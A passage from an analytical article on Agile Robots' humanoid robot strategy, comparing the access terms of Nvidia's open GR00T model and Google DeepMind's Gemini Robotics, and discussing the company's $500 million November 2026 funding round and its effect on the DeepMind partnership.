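Franka's history is a reason to take the plan seriously. If the SN became as common in laboratories as Franka's arms, Agile Robots would again supply the hardware used to train new robot models. Skills developed on the SN might also reach the company's industrial products, since Reuters describes the SN as a way to test skills for later use in factories and warehouses. Those skills would need further training on Agile ONE, though, because the larger robot has different proportions and hands.

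### What GR00T and Gemini offer a robot maker

GR00T and Gemini Robotics do a similar job, but the terms of access are very different.

| | GR00T 1.7 | Gemini Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the VLA | Open source | Version 2.5 for Google's robotics partners, On-Device 2 for trusted testers |
| Where it runs | On the robot's Jetson Thor computer in the Agile ONE SN | Mostly in a data centre in the 2025 design, with On-Device 2 as a version for the robot |
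| Who can fine-tune it | Anyone with the model, suitable data and enough computing power | Trusted testers can fine-tune On-Device; the terms for partners aren't public |
| What comes with it | Simulation, whole-body control and a training workflow | ER 2 for planning and checking |
| Who else can use it | Any competitor | Other partners, including Apptronik and Boston Dynamics |

An open model gives the robot maker more control. Suppose Agile Robots has spent 50 hours testing a connector station and found no failures in 3,000 attempts. It would want to keep that version of the model until it had tested a new one. It could do so by leaving the old version in place if it ran GR00T on the robot, but it would need Google to promise to keep the old version available if the model ran in Google's data centre.

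On-Device 2 runs on the robot too, but Agile Robots still needs Google's permission to use it. GR00T is labelled open source, but its code and trained model may have different licences, so a company planning to sell thousands of robots would have to check both.

The disadvantage of GR00T is that competitors can use it too, so any advantage Agile Robots gains has to come from its own demonstrations, controllers and hardware. The company also has to do more of the work itself, including finding out why a fine-tuned model keeps missing the socket. A partnership with DeepMind might bring help from the people who built Gemini Robotics, which could be more useful than access to the weights.

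It is unclear which of the two models works better on Agile Robots' machines. Success rates from different laboratories are hard to compare because they depend on the robot, the task and the amount of fine-tuning. Agile Robots is unusually well placed to find out, because it could train both models on the same demonstrations from a Diana 7, give each 500 attempts at the same plug and compare the failures. Neither company has disclosed any restriction on such comparisons in either agreement.

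Different parts of the system could also use different models. In the connector job, ER 2 could choose the grey cable and the upper socket while GR00T moved the arm. Engineers would need to connect the two, but any VLA that DeepMind didn't build would need similar work.

### The November funding round

On 12 November 2026 Agile Robots announced it had raised $500 million at a valuation of $8.5 billion. SoftBank led the round, which also included Nvidia, the Japanese industrial group Hitachi and the investment firm T.Capital. The company says it is now Europe's most valuable privately held robotics company, ahead of Neura Robotics, which was valued at about $7 billion in June.

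The amount was smaller than expected. In June, The Next Web's *SoftBank is reportedly in early talks to back an $800m Agile Robots* described negotiations over about $800 million, more than $300 million of it from SoftBank. Investors may have wanted to put in less, or Agile Robots may have preferred to sell fewer shares. The valuation discussed in June isn't known, so neither explanation is obviously more likely.

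Stanciuc notes that SoftBank has put robotics at the centre of its AI strategy and that Chinese regulators blocked its planned $5.4 billion purchase of ABB's robotics business. A larger investment in Agile Robots gives SoftBank another way into industrial robots, though not control of a manufacturer of ABB's size.

The valuation is about 25 times Sacra's revenue estimate for 2025 and 12 times the guidance for 2026, so investors are paying mainly for growth that hasn't happened yet. The valuation is also 8.5 times what it was in 2021. Agile Robots has grown a great deal since then, but some of that growth came from acquisitions, and the company doesn't expect to make a profit until 2028 or 2029.

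The company plans to spend the money on entering the US market, expanding in other countries, adding manufacturing capacity, hiring and developing new industrial applications. None of these purposes is specific to Gemini or GR00T. The factory near Munich can already build five times the number of robots planned for 2026, so the added capacity could be for other locations or other products. A US factory, for instance, might make selling there easier as the US restricts Chinese-made robots.

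The €450 million raised would pay for more than five years of research and development at the 2024 rate of about €83 million a year. It will probably run out sooner, because the company is larger now and building robots ahead of demand ties up a lot of money. If the parts for one humanoid cost $50,000, a stock of 2,000 would require $100 million, a fifth of the round.

Chen described the race to develop AI for robots as a capital-intensive "war". He had told Koetsier in September that endless capital wasn't enough and that robots had to create economic value in factories to pay for further growth. The two statements are compatible, but creating that value is harder than raising capital. Chen acknowledged that battery life, weight distribution and the quality of real-world training data are unresolved problems for humanoids. He also said the round leaves the company better placed to consider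 going public. A listing would be useful for outsiders because the prospectus would probably have to describe important supply agreements, possibly including the one with DeepMind.

### Does Nvidia's role weaken the DeepMind partnership?

The Nvidia agreement arguably competes with the DeepMind partnership. It specifies a robot, computer, model and production target, while Agile Robots and DeepMind have announced nothing comparable in eight months of partnership. Agile Robots has a limited number of engineers who can adapt a large model to a new robot, and those who work on GR00T aren't working on Gemini. If hundreds of laboratories develop skills for the SN with GR00T, Agile Robots will also have a growing reason to use the same model in its industrial robots. Nvidia is also now a shareholder, whereas Google isn't known to be one.

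Nvidia's stake is probably too small to let it dictate which model Agile Robots uses. If the $8.5 billion valuation includes the new money, all the investors in the round together bought about 6% of the company. SoftBank led the round and so presumably contributed the most, which would leave Nvidia with less than 3%. Nvidia may, however, have negotiated other rights along with its shares.

When Agile Robots launched Agile ONE in November 2025, it was already training the robot's own AI model on about 10,000 Nvidia processors in a German data centre run by Deutsche Telekom, heise online reported. DeepMind signed its agreement four months later and presumably knew about this, so it would be strange for DeepMind to regard the use of Nvidia's technology as a breach of trust.

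Other robot makers do the same. Ciupek lists ABB, Kuka and many others as users of Nvidia's products. One of them is Agility Robotics, which also tested DeepMind's ER model in 2025. DeepMind works with at least two makers of humanoids that compete with Agile ONE. A robot maker that depended entirely on Google's VLA would have no replacement ready if Google changed the price, restricted access or favoured another partner.

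The two projects also have different customers. The SN is for laboratories, which want a model they can open up and change. Gemini's VLA isn't available on those terms, so working with DeepMind was never likely to produce a robot like the SN. The partnership targets industrial work, where Agile Robots hasn't publicly committed to either model.

Ordinary caution is therefore the better explanation for the Nvidia agreement, but the agreement can still affect the partnership. With a usable alternative, Agile Robots can ask DeepMind for better terms, and it loses less if the partnership fails. DeepMind can no longer assume that recordings from Agile Robots' machines will benefit only Gemini, unless the contract guarantees it. If customers start receiving the industrial Agile ONE with GR00T and no Gemini option, it will be hard to argue that the partnership is still central to Agile Robots' plans.
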